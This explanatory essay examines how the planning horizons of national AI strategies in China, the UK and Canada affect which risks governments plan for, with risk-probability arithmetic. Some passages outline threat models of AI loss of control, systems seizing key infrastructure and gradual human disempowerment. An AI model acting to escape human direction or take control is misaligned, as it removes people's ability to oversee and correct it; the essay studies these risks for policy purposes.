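# How the planning horizon of national AI strategies shapes which risks they cover

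## National AI strategies, planning horizons and the timing of risks

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out what it wants artificial intelligence (AI) to do for the country and how it plans to get there. Many strategies cover the period up to a stated year, often 2030, but some name no year. The planning horizon is the number of years after publication that a strategy covers. It could be important for safety because some of the harms that researchers expect from AI would take more than a few years to arrive, and others would develop too gradually to be tied to a particular year. It is hard to establish whether the length of the horizon determines which risks a government plans for, partly because "horizon", "risk" and "long-term" each have several meanings.

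### What a national AI strategy is and does

National AI strategies have many different titles, so counting them requires a definition. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, include any document that is "strictly about AI" and "broadly scoped to an entire country". This definition includes action plans, strategic programmes and policy frameworks, but excludes general digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for one sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department.

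Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland adopted theirs later that year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a strategy, and by the end of 2022, 68 did. By the end of 2025, 95 of the 205 countries that Faveri and Bhasin searched had one, and another 30 strategies were in preparation. That is an increase of about nine countries a year since 2020. Many of the later adopters are poorer than the early ones. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the new strategies adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Most major economies have updated their first strategy or are doing so.

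Bareis and Katzenbach, in *Talking AI into Being*, studied the AI policy papers of China, the United States, France and Germany and called them "a hybrid of policy and discourse" that allocates resources and sets rules while also offering a picture of the future for others to work towards. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on countries' control over their own AI, adds that strategies steer institutions towards certain priorities, assign roles to firms and public bodies, and make some risks easier to see than others. Omissions therefore matter, because officials and companies guided by a strategy have little reason to prepare for a risk it leaves out.

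Unlike a strategy, a law is binding. Since August 2025, for example, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to disclose information about them and, for the riskiest models, to assess and reduce the dangers. A budget commits money. By Stanford HAI's count, the US government put roughly $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. A strategy may promise both laws and money, but legislators still have to pass the laws and approve the funding, so Stanford HAI treats a published strategy as evidence of intent, not of progress.

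A risk register is a government's list of serious dangers, each with an estimate of how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is one. Compilers of a register start with possible harms, whereas drafters of an AI strategy usually start with goals and include a risk if it affects one of them. A risk's absence from a strategy is therefore weak evidence that the government isn't addressing it. Faveri and Bhasin found national security among the goals of only 15 of the 74 strategies they coded, and suggest that governments may deal with it in separate documents.

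### Vision dates, action windows and assessment windows

A government can work with three horizons at once. The vision date is the year by which it aims to meet the overall goals of its strategy. The action window is the period within which the strategy's concrete, dated commitments fall, such as opening a laboratory by a given month or reporting to parliament by a given year. The assessment window is the period over which it estimates how likely and how severe a risk is, normally in a risk register. The UK Government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) that officials assess the likelihood of a flood or an accident over the next five years, but look only two years ahead for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change much faster.

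A hypothetical country publishes an AI strategy in January 2027, aiming to have the region's leading AI economy by 2035. Its dated commitments are a public supercomputer by the end of 2027, AI training for 5,000 teachers by 2028, and a review of procurement rules by the end of 2029. The civil-emergencies office separately rates AI-related dangers over the next two years. The vision therefore extends eight years, the commitments three, and the risk assessment two.

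Suppose that by 2033 the country's hospitals and tax office depend on one foreign supplier's AI and cannot switch away from it. This would happen before the strategy's vision date of 2035, but no official has the task of addressing this risk, and none has estimated its likelihood. Someone who looked only at the vision date would conclude that the strategy covers a long enough period.

### Acute, slow-building and transformative risks

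An acute risk is a discrete event that would require an emergency response. British officials give a major fire, a flood and a terrorist attack as examples. An AI example is criminals using AI to automate a cyber attack on a water company. The UK Government notes that AI makes such attacks faster and easier to launch, and the 2026 register has a new entry for attacks on water infrastructure. Another AI example would be a blackout after the failure of an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid.

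A slow-building risk is harm that accumulates gradually, with no single event to mark it. Examples include growing dependence on a few suppliers of AI and the erosion of privacy as AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell. The British term is "chronic" risk, and the guide to the register lists the evolving impact of AI as one, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including one entry for AI and one for the dominance of global technology companies. The *Analysis* does not use the usual scoring by probability and impact, which it describes as less effective for such systemic and enduring problems. Estimating how likely a risk is within five years makes little sense when it has already begun.

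A transformative risk is the risk of harm from AI capable enough to change an economy, a state or human control over events. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, lists the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or corporations, and advanced systems possibly pursuing goals at odds with human welfare. In the worst case, the second leads to loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control.

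"Transformative" describes a risk's scale, while "acute" and "slow-building" describe its speed, so the categories overlap. AI systems that seized control of key infrastructure within days would pose a risk that is both acute and transformative. The same loss of human control could also take decades.

### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts were sorting AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain leading to harm. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, which considers how technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

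Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the European railway network before the First World War as a historical illustration. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to bring on a war that few leaders wanted. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew a comparison with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. For AI, they described how better data processing might let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines. Each side would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They also listed monopolistic markets, worker displacement and loss of privacy.

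Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad while their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

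The term "structural risk" describes the cause of a harm, not how quickly it arrives. Nuclear escalation would take hours or days, while the growth of a monopoly would take years. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that if the category means risks in which structural causes are "especially important", its boundaries are vague, since almost any harm has some structural cause. The idea is most useful here because structural causes can build up within a government's planning period even if the resulting harm falls outside it.

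### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a slow-building AI risk. It argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its own institutions without a sudden leap in AI capability or any AI system plotting to take power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, pay for labour has held at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have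 less influence over what firms make.

A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to educate them and keep their consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, and a state that automates their jobs also loses this check on its power.

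Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society can correct another. If the state redistributes AI profits to people who no longer earn, those people become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies that gain from automation can spend some of the gains on lobbying for more of it. Firms and workers who expect automation also stop investing in human skills, which brings automation closer.

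Much of this process could look like success, which is a problem for anyone planning by the calendar. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, output grows and people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions falls, so the change would not be visible in GDP. They suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

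This argument describes mechanisms rather than measurements, and it depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across almost all kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they commonly assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long stall would leave the process incomplete. Sources also disagree somewhat on how the process would end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In that case, an official who assesses only the final, acute event would be considering a slow-building risk very late.

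### "Near-term", "long-term" and already under way

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and one can change without the others. People tend to use "long-term" for effects that are distant, speculative and catastrophic, and that come from very advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Labelling gradual disempowerment "long-term" and the cyber attack "near-term" would therefore leave unclear which of the four differences is meant.

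The confusion has sidetracked debates about AI risk. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive.

Advanced AI has become less closely associated with the distant future since 2020. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offered British policymakers five plausible futures, which it said were not government policy. In one, AI progress takes off, with strong growth, widespread loss of jobs and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A transformative risk can therefore fall within quite a short planning horizon. Prunkl and Whittlestone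 also thought that researchers were neglecting effects five to ten years away, which means 2025 to 2030 if counted from their paper.

Present-day systems can have very long-lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention injustices that current algorithms entrench, and changing norms about personal data. The clearest figures are for dependence on suppliers. Two companies controlled 70–90% of the UK cloud computing market in 2023, according to the UK Government, and their customers may find it hard to switch. Tran writes that an essential public service leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace identity and monitoring services, and retrain staff. Each further system that a ministry builds on the same platform adds to this work. The market figure shows that the conditions for serious harm from this dependence exist in Britain, but not that such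 harm has occurred. Iluobe and Selvan similarly see technological dependence and governance lock-in "building up now" in Africa.

A slow-building risk has at least two dates, one when it starts to accumulate and one when the damage becomes plain, and years may separate them. A strategy that runs to 2030 can end before the second date but still include the first. If the government leaves out such a risk, the planning horizon alone cannot be the reason. Officials may count a risk only from the year in which they expect visible damage, in which case a longer horizon would bring more such risks into the plan. Or they may have written the strategy to promote growth, left the risk to another ministry, or doubted the evidence for it, in which case a strategy for 2050 would omit much the same risks as one for 2030.

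## The time horizons that published strategies set

Governments rarely state a planning horizon as a number of years. A reader has to work it out from the dates in a strategy, and two careful readers can get different horizons from the same document. Seven plans that China, the United Kingdom and Canada published between 2017 and 2026 have horizons of three to 13 years.

### Seven plans from three countries

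On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which has separate goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, provides the English text in *Full Translation* (2017). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued a three-year plan for the AI industry, ending in 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several documents that add detail to the longer plan.

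On 26 August 2025 China's State Council released its "AI Plus" policy, the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

China's legislature adopted the country's 15th five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, at the end of a session that closed on 12 March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. The government published it the next day, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported. The plan covers far more than AI, so it is not a national AI strategy in Faveri and Bhasin's sense. EUCLERA's English translation, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists more than 60 chapters, including one on Hong Kong and Macao. This comparison includes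 the plan because DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes it as "a central orienting document" for Chinese policy through 2030.

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, and ministers presented it as a ten-year plan. The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* followed on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford wrote its 50 recommendations at the request of the technology secretary, and the government responded to each one the same day in a document with the same title.

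The newest of the seven is *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All", by the Government of Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it on 4 June 2026, according to the ministerial news release *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

In the table, "years ahead" is the year of the furthest goal minus the year of publication, except for the Chinese industry plan, which is listed as three years, the period in its title. The method is crude because "by 2030" can mean the first or last day of that year. It also gives four years for the Chinese five-year plan, because the legislature adopted the plan in March of its first year.

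| Plan | Published | Vision date | Years ahead | Latest dated commitment | Checkpoints and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, New Generation AI Development Plan | 20 July 2017 | 2030 | 13 | Industry targets for 2030 | Stage targets for 2020 and 2025 |
| China, three-year AI industry plan | Translated January 2018 | 2020 | 3 | 2020 | Ended with the first stage of the 2017 plan |
| UK, National AI Strategy | September 2021 | 2031 ("next ten years") | 10 | "Next 12 months and beyond" | Indicators at "regular intervals"; no review date |
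| UK, AI Opportunities Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | None overall; furthest target 2030 | 5 | Financial year 2030/31 | Progress update in January 2026 |
| China, AI Plus | 26 August 2025 | 2035 | 10 | Adoption target for 2030; general goal for 2035 | Stage targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| China, 15th five-year plan | March 2026 | 2030 | 4 | 2030 | A new plan normally follows on expiry |
| Canada, AI for All | 4 June 2026 | None overall; furthest target 2034 | 8 | Business adoption target for 2034 | Promise to "review and update"; no date |

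### How many plans end in 2030

Five of the seven plans have at least one goal for 2030, including all four published since the start of 2025. Three of the five have no later goals: China's 2017 plan, its current five-year plan, and the British plan of 2025. The Chinese industry plan, which ended in 2020, and the British strategy of 2021 have no goal for 2030.

The goals for 2030 have little in common apart from the date. In 2017 China's State Council wanted the country to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025 it wanted adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 90% by then. Clifford asked the British government to increase the capacity of its public AI computers at least 20-fold by 2030. In Canada, partnerships that the government was still finalising proposed 850 megawatts of computing capacity for 2030.

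Three of the plans run for five years or less: the Chinese industry plan, the current five-year plan and the British plan of 2025. Whether the British horizon is five years or ten is debatable, because it depends on whether a related roadmap counts. Clifford also recommended a ten-year investment commitment for computing infrastructure, and the government replied that it would set out a ten-year "roadmap for compute", which would run to about 2035.

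Neither the British plan of 2025 nor the Canadian strategy sets a single date for meeting its overall goals. The table uses the furthest target instead, but a researcher could just as well code both as open-ended. Press reports emphasize different periods for the Canadian strategy. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) described a plan for the next ten years, although the strategy's furthest target is eight years away. Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) led with job creation over the next five years and then gave the 2034 target.

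There is little evidence that later strategies have shorter horizons. China's horizon for AI fell from 13 years in 2017 to ten in 2025, and Britain's fell from ten years to five. But Canada's strategy, the most recent, has a longer horizon than the British plan published 17 months earlier. Two pairs of documents are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the comparison in one pair depends on how the reader treats a roadmap.

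Planning horizons could also shorten without any government becoming more short-sighted. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 26 were published from 2017 to 2019 and 17 in 2024 and 2025. If, for illustration, all of them ended in 2030, the average horizon would be 11.4 years for the earlier group and 5.7 for the later one. It would have halved because the later strategies were published closer to the same end year. A study of whether governments have become more short-sighted would have to separate this effect from a real change in how far ahead they want to plan.

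### How a fixed end date shrinks the window

A plan's horizon also shortens as the plan ages. China's 2017 plan looked 13 years ahead when the State Council released it. It had nine years left in 2021, five in 2025 and four in 2026. If a government keeps a plan in force until it expires, the officials who consult it will on average look ahead about half the original horizon, or six and a half years for China's plan.

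Readers need both a strategy's publication date and its end date to work out how far ahead it plans. A strategy running to 2030 was a long-range plan in 2017 but would be a rather short one today. A government that is only now drafting its strategy and copies the 2030 end date from an early adopter will plan less than a third as far ahead as that country did.

Governments can lengthen their planning horizon again by publishing a new plan with a later end date. China did this in 2025, when its 2017 plan had five years left. The State Council released the AI Plus policy, which extended the horizon to 2035, ten years away. Both plans set goals for 2030, and China's five-year plan adds a further set.

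The plan Britain adopted in January 2025 reached no further than the strategy it replaced, except on computing, for which the government promised a ten-year roadmap. The old strategy, announced in September 2021, covered ten years and so ran to September 2031. The furthest target in Clifford's plan was for 2030, and the government's last delivery date was the financial year 2030/31, which ends in March 2031.

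Under a series of five-year plans, the time left in the current plan shrinks from five years to nothing, then returns to five when the next plan begins. An official who drafts a measure at the start of 2029 will have two years left in China's current plan, but would have five years under the next plan if they drafted it at the start of 2031. The AI Plus policy partly offsets this because it continues to 2035, but its goals for that year are much more general.

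A government could avoid the problem with a rolling plan, extending the end date by a year every year so that a ten-year plan always covered the next ten years. None of the seven works this way. Canada comes closest. Its government concedes that AI is "moving faster than any strategy can anticipate" and commits to keep reviewing the plan, but it sets no date for a review and does not promise that an update would move the 2034 target or add a later one.

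### Britain's ten-year plan and its twelve-month "long term"

The vision date and action window differ widely in Britain's 2021 AI strategy. Ministers called it "our ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". They assumed that over the coming decade, access to people, data, computing power and finance would drive progress, AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, and regulation would have to keep up. Their goals were significant growth in AI discoveries made and commercialised in Britain, the greatest possible economic gain from AI, and the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system for governing it. None had a numerical target or an intermediate date.

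The summary of key actions, a few pages into the document, uses a very different time scale. It sorts 39 actions under three headings and defines the long term as starting a year after publication.

| Heading | Period | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Next 3 months, to December 2021 | 10 | Publish a defence AI strategy; consult on copyright and patents |
| Medium term | Next 6 months, to March 2022 | 15 | Publish a white paper on governing AI; review the country's computing needs |
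| Long term | Next 12 months and beyond, from September 2022 | 14 | Review semiconductor supply chains; launch a national AI research programme |

Officials thus had six months, or 5% of the plan's ten years, to carry out 25 of the 39 actions. The remaining 14 have no deadline, because "and beyond" could refer to any of the following nine years. A few have a recognisable end, such as the launch of the research programme. Others are ongoing activities, in which the government would "continue" its existing schemes for diversity in AI, "monitor and use" its powers over foreign investment, and "work with" various partners. An official could truthfully report that such an action was under way in 2022, 2026 or 2031.

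In the governance chapter of the same document, ministers used "long term" in a second sense, for the possible arrival of AGI that does not share human aims, which nobody expected within 12 months. The action table includes some work on that subject. The medium-term list, which the government gave itself six months to complete, includes setting up "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" for AI safety. The last item on the long-term list is to find out how the public sector can reduce catastrophic risks. The government set no date for acting on what the horizon scanning might find.

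The ministers wrote that the document set out strategic intent, and that "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage would follow later in 2021. They also promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals and to correct course if the country fell behind. A diagram links the government's activities over ten years to outcomes such as wider adoption of AI and greater public trust, and then to the vision. On this reading, the 39 actions were only an opening list for the decade, which was sensible because a ministry can't usefully schedule consultations eight years ahead.

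That defence explains why the list is short, but the strategy still had no dated steps between the consultations planned for 2021 and where the government wanted Britain to be in 2031.

### The British plan of 2025

The January 2025 plan has more dates and spreads them somewhat further. The government's response gives a delivery timeline for each of the 50 recommendations. Forty have their first or only date in 2025. One consultation had a date at the end of 2024, and one recommendation depended on the launch of a new digital office. The other eight have later dates, with six in 2026, one in autumn 2027, and one that runs to the financial year 2030/31.

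Even the dates in 2025 were often deadlines for reporting rather than completion. For 20 of the 40 recommendations, the government promised only an update or further details by the stated time. For example, it promised an "update in Autumn 2025" on its plan to build a service for expanding successful AI trials across the public sector. Such dates usefully commit officials to describe their progress, but they do not show when the service itself should exist.

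The commitment that runs to 2030/31 concerns the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small companies. Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030, starting within six months. The government agreed and said it would begin with a new supercomputer that would at least double the existing capacity. The latest delivery date for any other recommendation is autumn 2027, when universities were to have support for training more AI graduates. Clifford's goal of training tens of thousands of additional AI professionals by 2030 therefore runs about three years past the last dated action that serves it.

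Clifford acknowledged that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but still wanted ten years of investment behind the infrastructure plan. The document therefore has three time horizons, which a single figure in a table does not show. The administrative measures run for a year or two, the computing and skills targets for five years, and the proposed investment for ten.

The government published a progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), in January 2026, a year after the plan. The technology secretary had also set up a unit to report regularly on delivery. Such checks can reveal that a department has missed a deadline, but they don't extend the period the plan covers. When the update came out, the dates the government had set for most of the recommendations had passed.

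### China's three stages

Unlike the British strategy of 2021, China's 2017 plan sets dated steps between the present and its vision. Its three stages end after three, eight and 13 years, and each has the same kinds of targets.

| By | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
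| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The core industry has to grow by about 22% a year between the first two targets and by about 20% a year between the second and the third. The planners evidently treated the last stage as a continuation of the earlier ones at nearly the same pace. Related industries, however, have to grow by 38% a year in the middle stage and 15% in the last. An official could compare the results with the plan in 2020 and 2025, and so find problems before 2030.

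The stages also set deadlines for governance. The State Council wanted the first AI laws, and a capacity to assess and control the security of AI systems, by 2025, which gave officials eight years. The targets for law are much vaguer than those for industry, since "initial establishment" of laws could mean anything from one statute to a dozen. But because they have dates, a critic can ask in a given year whether the government has met them.

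China's three-year industry plan added detail that would have been hard to include in its 13-year plan. According to DigiChina, it gave more immediate guidance up to 2020 and included concrete metrics for measuring progress. The 13-year plan set the overall direction, while the three-year plan guided action and was timed to end at the longer plan's first checkpoint. Britain promised a similar arrangement in 2021, when ministers said that a plan for the first stage of their strategy would follow, but the strategy did not say when that stage would end.

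China's AI Plus policy still sets goals in stages, but the last stage is less detailed. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It gives no figure for 2035, saying only that China will "have fully entered" a new stage of the intelligent economy and the smart society, which will support the wider aim of basically achieving socialist modernisation. The policy formally covers ten years, but its measurable targets cover only the first five, whereas those in the 2017 plan covered all 13 years.

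### Canada's five-year and eight-year targets

In its June 2026 strategy, the Canadian government dated several of the results it wants but set no deadline for most of the actions. The British government did almost the reverse in 2021, when it dated the beginning of its plan and left the end vague.

Canada's strategy lists 11 outcomes, four of which have a date. By 2031 the government wants up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people, up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption, and a world-leading supercomputer. By 2034 it wants 60% of businesses to use AI, up from 12% now. The other seven outcomes have no date, including a 3% increase in GDP, which the government values at nearly 200 billion Canadian dollars.

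Only the adoption target extends the horizon beyond five years. To meet it, adoption would have to rise by 48 percentage points in eight years, an average of six points a year. At a steady rate, adoption would be 36% in 2030 and 42% in 2031, but the strategy sets no intermediate figures. Adoption of a new technology seldom grows steadily, so a government that found adoption at 25% in 2030 could argue that growth was about to speed up, and there would be no published checkpoint to measure it against. China's planners set figures for both 2027 and 2030 for a similar kind of goal.

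The strategy sets no dates for the ten key actions in its first pillar, on protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy. They include new privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, and 50 million Canadian dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies AI risks and evaluates models. The government could still act quickly, since a bill can reach parliament without a deadline in a strategy. But the eight-year horizon comes from a target for business adoption, so it doesn't show when these protections should be working.

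The latest dated action in both Britain's 2025 plan and Canada's strategy is to build computing capacity. Britain's AI Research Resource is due by 2030/31 and Canada's supercomputer by 2031. A strategy's longest horizon may therefore apply to only one programme.

### What the table cannot show

The seven plans come from three governments and are not a sample of the 95 countries with a strategy. The table leaves out the United States, the European Union, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Kenya, Ghana and the African Union. Its counts therefore don't measure how common 2030 is as an end date worldwide, or how many strategies have no end date. Adding a dozen more plans could easily change the proportions.

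In the largest existing comparison of national AI strategies, Faveri and Bhasin recorded each strategy's year of publication and coded its goals, approaches and principles, but not its end date or planning horizon. They left out 11 strategies that were not in English and could not obtain those of ten countries, including Ghana, Iran and Latvia. A table drawn from the accessible English texts would therefore miss any difference in how far ahead the excluded countries plan.

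Translation causes little difficulty in measuring a strategy's horizon, but it can obscure which risks the strategy covers. The translators of the AI Plus policy point out that one Chinese word means both "safety" and "security", so they had to choose between the two each time it appeared.

Governments also have unpublished plans, and published plans on other subjects. The British strategy of 2021 refers readers to separate strategies for defence, cyber security and national resilience, any of which could look further ahead. The latest year mentioned in Canada's AI strategy is 2050, by which time the country will need to double its electricity infrastructure. That date comes from Canada's National Electricity Strategy, and the AI strategy mentions it because data centres need power. The Canadian government plans 24 years ahead for its electricity grid, but its furthest target for AI itself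 is eight years away.

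## How a fixed time window screens out risks

A time window can keep a risk out of a government's plans in three ways. The risk may be unlikely to strike before the window closes (arrival). It may build up without producing any event that officials would count (accumulation). Or it may enter the window too late for the government to build a defence (lead time). Arrival and accumulation depend on the assessment window, and lead time depends on whichever window prompts officials to act. A distant vision date does little about any of the three. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in national AI strategies, so the AI figures below are round numbers that illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of real risks.

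### Arrival

Suppose that an event has the same probability, p, in every year, and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through a single year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one event is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

Engineers use this formula to decide how strong to make structures. *UFC 4-159-03* (2005), a US military engineering standard, gives the example of a ship that stays at one site for 20 years and has an 18.2% chance of meeting at least one event of a size that occurs, on average, once a century. *What's Your Flood Risk?*, a guide from the US disaster agency FEMA, gives homes in high-risk areas a 1 in 4 chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, which works out to about 1% a year. A homeowner who looked only one year ahead might reasonably ignore that risk.

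A risk with a constant 2% chance of occurring each year has about a 4% chance of occurring within two years, 10% within five and 18% within ten. A longer window raises the probability of every constant risk but doesn't change their order, since a 2% annual risk remains more likely than a 1% one over any period. If officials rank constant risks by probability and work down the list, the length of the window doesn't affect which risks come first.

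The length of the window matters if planners apply a fixed cut-off. A risk with a 2% yearly probability has about a 4% chance of occurring within two years and a 10% chance within five, so an office that ignores anything below 5% would drop it over the shorter window and keep it over the longer one. Britain uses a two-year window for malicious acts and a five-year window for accidents, so a malicious act would get the lower figure and an equally likely accident the higher one. A cut-off is most likely to exclude rare catastrophes. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, which models the survival of civilisations under nuclear threat, puts the yearly hazard on high alert at roughly 0.1% to 1%. That is at most 5% over five years, but roughly 5% to 39% over 50.

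Many AI risks are unlikely to stay constant, because AI systems are becoming more capable and more organisations are using them. If the probability changes from year to year, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T), where p_t is the probability in year t. The table compares the constant 2% risk with one that starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year.

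| Window | Constant risk (2% every year) | Rising risk (0% in year 1, 1% in year 2, and so on) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 1% |
| 5 years | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 18% | 37% |

Officials looking two years ahead would consider the constant risk four times as likely as the rising one. At five years the two tie because their yearly probabilities have the same sum. The constant risk contributes two percentage points a year, or ten in total, and the rising risk contributes 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, which is also ten. Over ten years the sums are 20 for the constant risk and 45 for the rising one, which makes the rising risk about twice as likely.

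Hydrologists encountered this problem with floods, which are becoming more frequent in some places. In *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk for Nonstationary Hydrologic Extreme Events*, Salas and Obeysekera (2014) extended the standard calculation to probabilities that change over time, and found that the results can differ considerably from those for a constant risk. Read and Vogel (2016) warn in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards* that ignoring an upward trend can lead analysts to grossly overestimate a structure's reliability. The rising risk in the table, for example, averages 0.5% a year over the first two years. A planner who assumed that this average would continue would expect a 5% chance of an event within ten years, but the true figure is 37%.

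Planners can also overestimate a risk. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* finds that nuclear hazards appear to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, so a planner who extrapolated from the worst years would have overestimated the danger. A short window hides a risk only if the risk is growing or a cut-off excludes it.

A growing risk eventually shows up in repeated assessments, even when the window is fixed. If officials repeat the five-year assessment after five years, the yearly probability rises from 5% to 9% over the new window, and the chance of at least one event is about 30%. A two-year window at that point would give about 11%, roughly what the five-year window gave at the start. A short window therefore delays the warning, and how much the delay matters depends on how long a defence takes to build.

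### Accumulation

The arrival formula only works for harms that come as distinct events. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The paper argues that this definition overlooks another causal path, in which smaller harms that analysts usually classify as ethical or social risks gradually accumulate and pass critical thresholds. The argument concerns existential risk, but less severe harms could follow the same pattern.

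Suppose a government has 200 essential public services and moves five of them a year onto one foreign supplier's AI. It could cope with losing the supplier as long as fewer than 100 services depended on it. The number reaches 100 in year 20. Every move was a routine purchase, and the supplier has never had a serious outage. A register that counts events would have nothing to record over those 20 years, even though by the end the government could no longer manage without the supplier.

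A longer window would not solve this problem on its own. Officials might find that a major outage was more likely over 30 years, but they would still need to measure separately how many services had come to depend on the supplier, and whether the government could switch if the supplier raised its prices or its home country imposed sanctions.

Steady growth is also an easy case, because anyone who does count the services can project it. If the number instead doubled every four years and still reached 100 in year 20, it would be only 25 in year 12, and half of the build-up would come in the last four years. Officials would also have to know where the threshold was, and they might find out only after crossing it.

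### Lead time

Suppose a government wants independent tests of AI systems before hospitals use them. It needs two years to pass a law, then one to recruit staff and three to build the test facilities, so the lead time is six years. Serious harm will begin in year 8 if nothing changes. The government's AI strategy has a rolling five-year window.

The harm, which arrives in year 8, first falls within the government's five-year window in year 3. If the government starts work on the tests then, they will be working in year 9, one year too late. To have them ready in time, it would have had to start in year 2, when its window reached only to year 7.

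The general condition follows from the same steps. Let H be the year of the harm, W the length of the window and L the lead time. The harm comes into view in year H − W, and the protection is ready in year H − W + L. To be in time, this must be no later than H:

H − W + L ≤ H, and therefore W ≥ L

With a rolling window, the window must be at least as long as the lead time for building defences against a harm. This condition is the same whether the harm is eight years away or 80. A government that keeps looking ahead doesn't need a 50-year window to prepare for a harm 50 years away, provided that it could build its defences within the window it has.

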